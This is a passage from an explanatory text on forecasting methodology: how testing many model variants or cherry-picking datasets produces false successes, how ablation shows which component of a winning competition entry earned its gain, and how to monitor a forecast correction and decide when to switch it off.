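Trying many variants adds a second source of luck. Gogas simulated 100 series of 300 months for each of four settings and tested ten models on the last 60 months of each series. In two settings the series was a random walk, so no model could truly forecast better than the latest value. In the other two, a predictor explained 5% or 30% of the variance of the monthly changes. The table shows how often the result counted as a success under different rules.

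| Rule for declaring success | No real signal | 5% signal | 30% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test period has a lower error than the benchmark | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen beforehand has a lower error | 21–25% | 41% | 81% |
| Model chosen beforehand has a significantly lower error | 0–1% | 5% | 36% |
| Test that allows for the search over all ten models | 1–5% | 9% | 43% |

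Choosing the correction beforehand removes only some of the false successes, and a significance test removes nearly all the rest. But the strict rule also misses 95% of the weak signals. Many corrections yield gains about as small as the weak signal's, so a non-significant result on one series is little evidence that a correction doesn't work. Testing on more series is better than loosening the rule.

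US unemployment shows both problems. Gogas selected models on data up to early 2010 and tested them on the following 15 years, when unemployment once rose by more than ten percentage points in a single month (April 2020). The selected models had errors 9% to 35% higher than those of a forecast that repeats the latest value. Twelve months ahead, a boosted-tree model that Gogas had not selected had an error 19% lower. A researcher who compared all ten models on the test period could have reported that as a finding, but it was not significant after adjusting for the comparison of ten models (*p* = 0.12).

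Researchers can also select favourable datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on 13 datasets. A researcher who reported only four well-chosen datasets could have presented 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. The risk of wrongly naming a method the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three. These figures show how much selective reporting could distort results, but not how often it happens. Readers of a paper that reports only successes usually can't tell how many datasets and variants were dropped.

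### Which component earned the gain

Even a sound ranking compares whole systems. Bojer points out that the same algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some competition entries and lost to them in others, so the algorithm alone can't explain success. The winner and the third-placed team in M5's quantile contest used similar input data but differed in every component that Bojer compared, from data preparation to post-processing, so their ranks can't show which differences mattered. Missing information makes the causes of success even harder to identify, as the organisers of the main M5 contest obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods.

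Ablation isolates the effect of each component by switching them off one at a time. For the winning quantile method, Bojer would start with the unusual parts, including the post-processing, the weighted sampling of training data and the removal of holiday months.

The measured effect of a correction depends on what else is in the system. Suppose a base forecast has an error of 100. A bias correction alone lowers it to 92, averaging with a second model alone lowers it to 90, and both together lower it to 89. Removing the bias correction from the full system raises the error by only 1 point, although adding it to the base forecast lowered the error by 8, because the two steps remove some of the same error. A useful ablation therefore includes the error with each component alone as well as with each one removed. It also covers several test periods and, for models with random starting values,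 several random seeds.

Some winners have reported such comparisons themselves. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, the winner of a 2014 Walmart contest could have won with just one of the models in the final combination. The winner of a 2015 contest for the drugstore chain Rossmann gained about 5% by averaging several boosted-tree models instead of using the best one.

### Monitoring a correction and switching it off

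A correction that passes the test can still stop working later. Hewamalage and colleagues describe prequential evaluation, which scores each new forecast before the model is updated with the outcome. This lets a forecaster detect a change while the model is in use. They cite evidence that a sliding window of recent errors works better for this than the full record. To monitor a correction, the forecaster also has to keep the uncorrected forecast and score both.

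The difference between the two scores is noisy. Suppose the shop adds 3 units to every forecast, and the noise in its errors has a standard deviation of 10. While the true bias is 3, the correction lowers the mean squared error by 9. If the bias disappears, the correction raises the mean squared error by 9. But the difference in squared error for a single month has a standard deviation of 60. If the manager averages the difference over 24 months and drops the correction when it has raised the error, the manager has a 23% chance of dropping it if it still helps and a 23% chance of keeping it if it does harm. Both chances fall to 7% after eight years of monthly data. Monitoring works much faster when a firm can pool many products whose errors are largely independent.

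These rules suit most corrections:

- Before starting, write down the error measure, the window and the loss at which the correction stops.
- If the evidence is unclear, halve the correction. If the next separate window also shows a loss, switch it off.
- Switch it off at once if the base model or the definition of the data changes, because the calibration sample no longer describes the current errors. Keep calculating it in the background, and restore it only if it passes a new test.
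- Limit each adjustment to the largest size that occurred in testing.
- For prediction intervals, count the misses. With 50 independent outcomes, calibrated 90% intervals should miss about five, and ten or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time.
- Don't choose products to check by their sales. As with coverage on days of extreme weather, selecting by outcome makes even good forecasts look biased, a trap that *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes for best and worst sellers. Group products by their forecasts instead.
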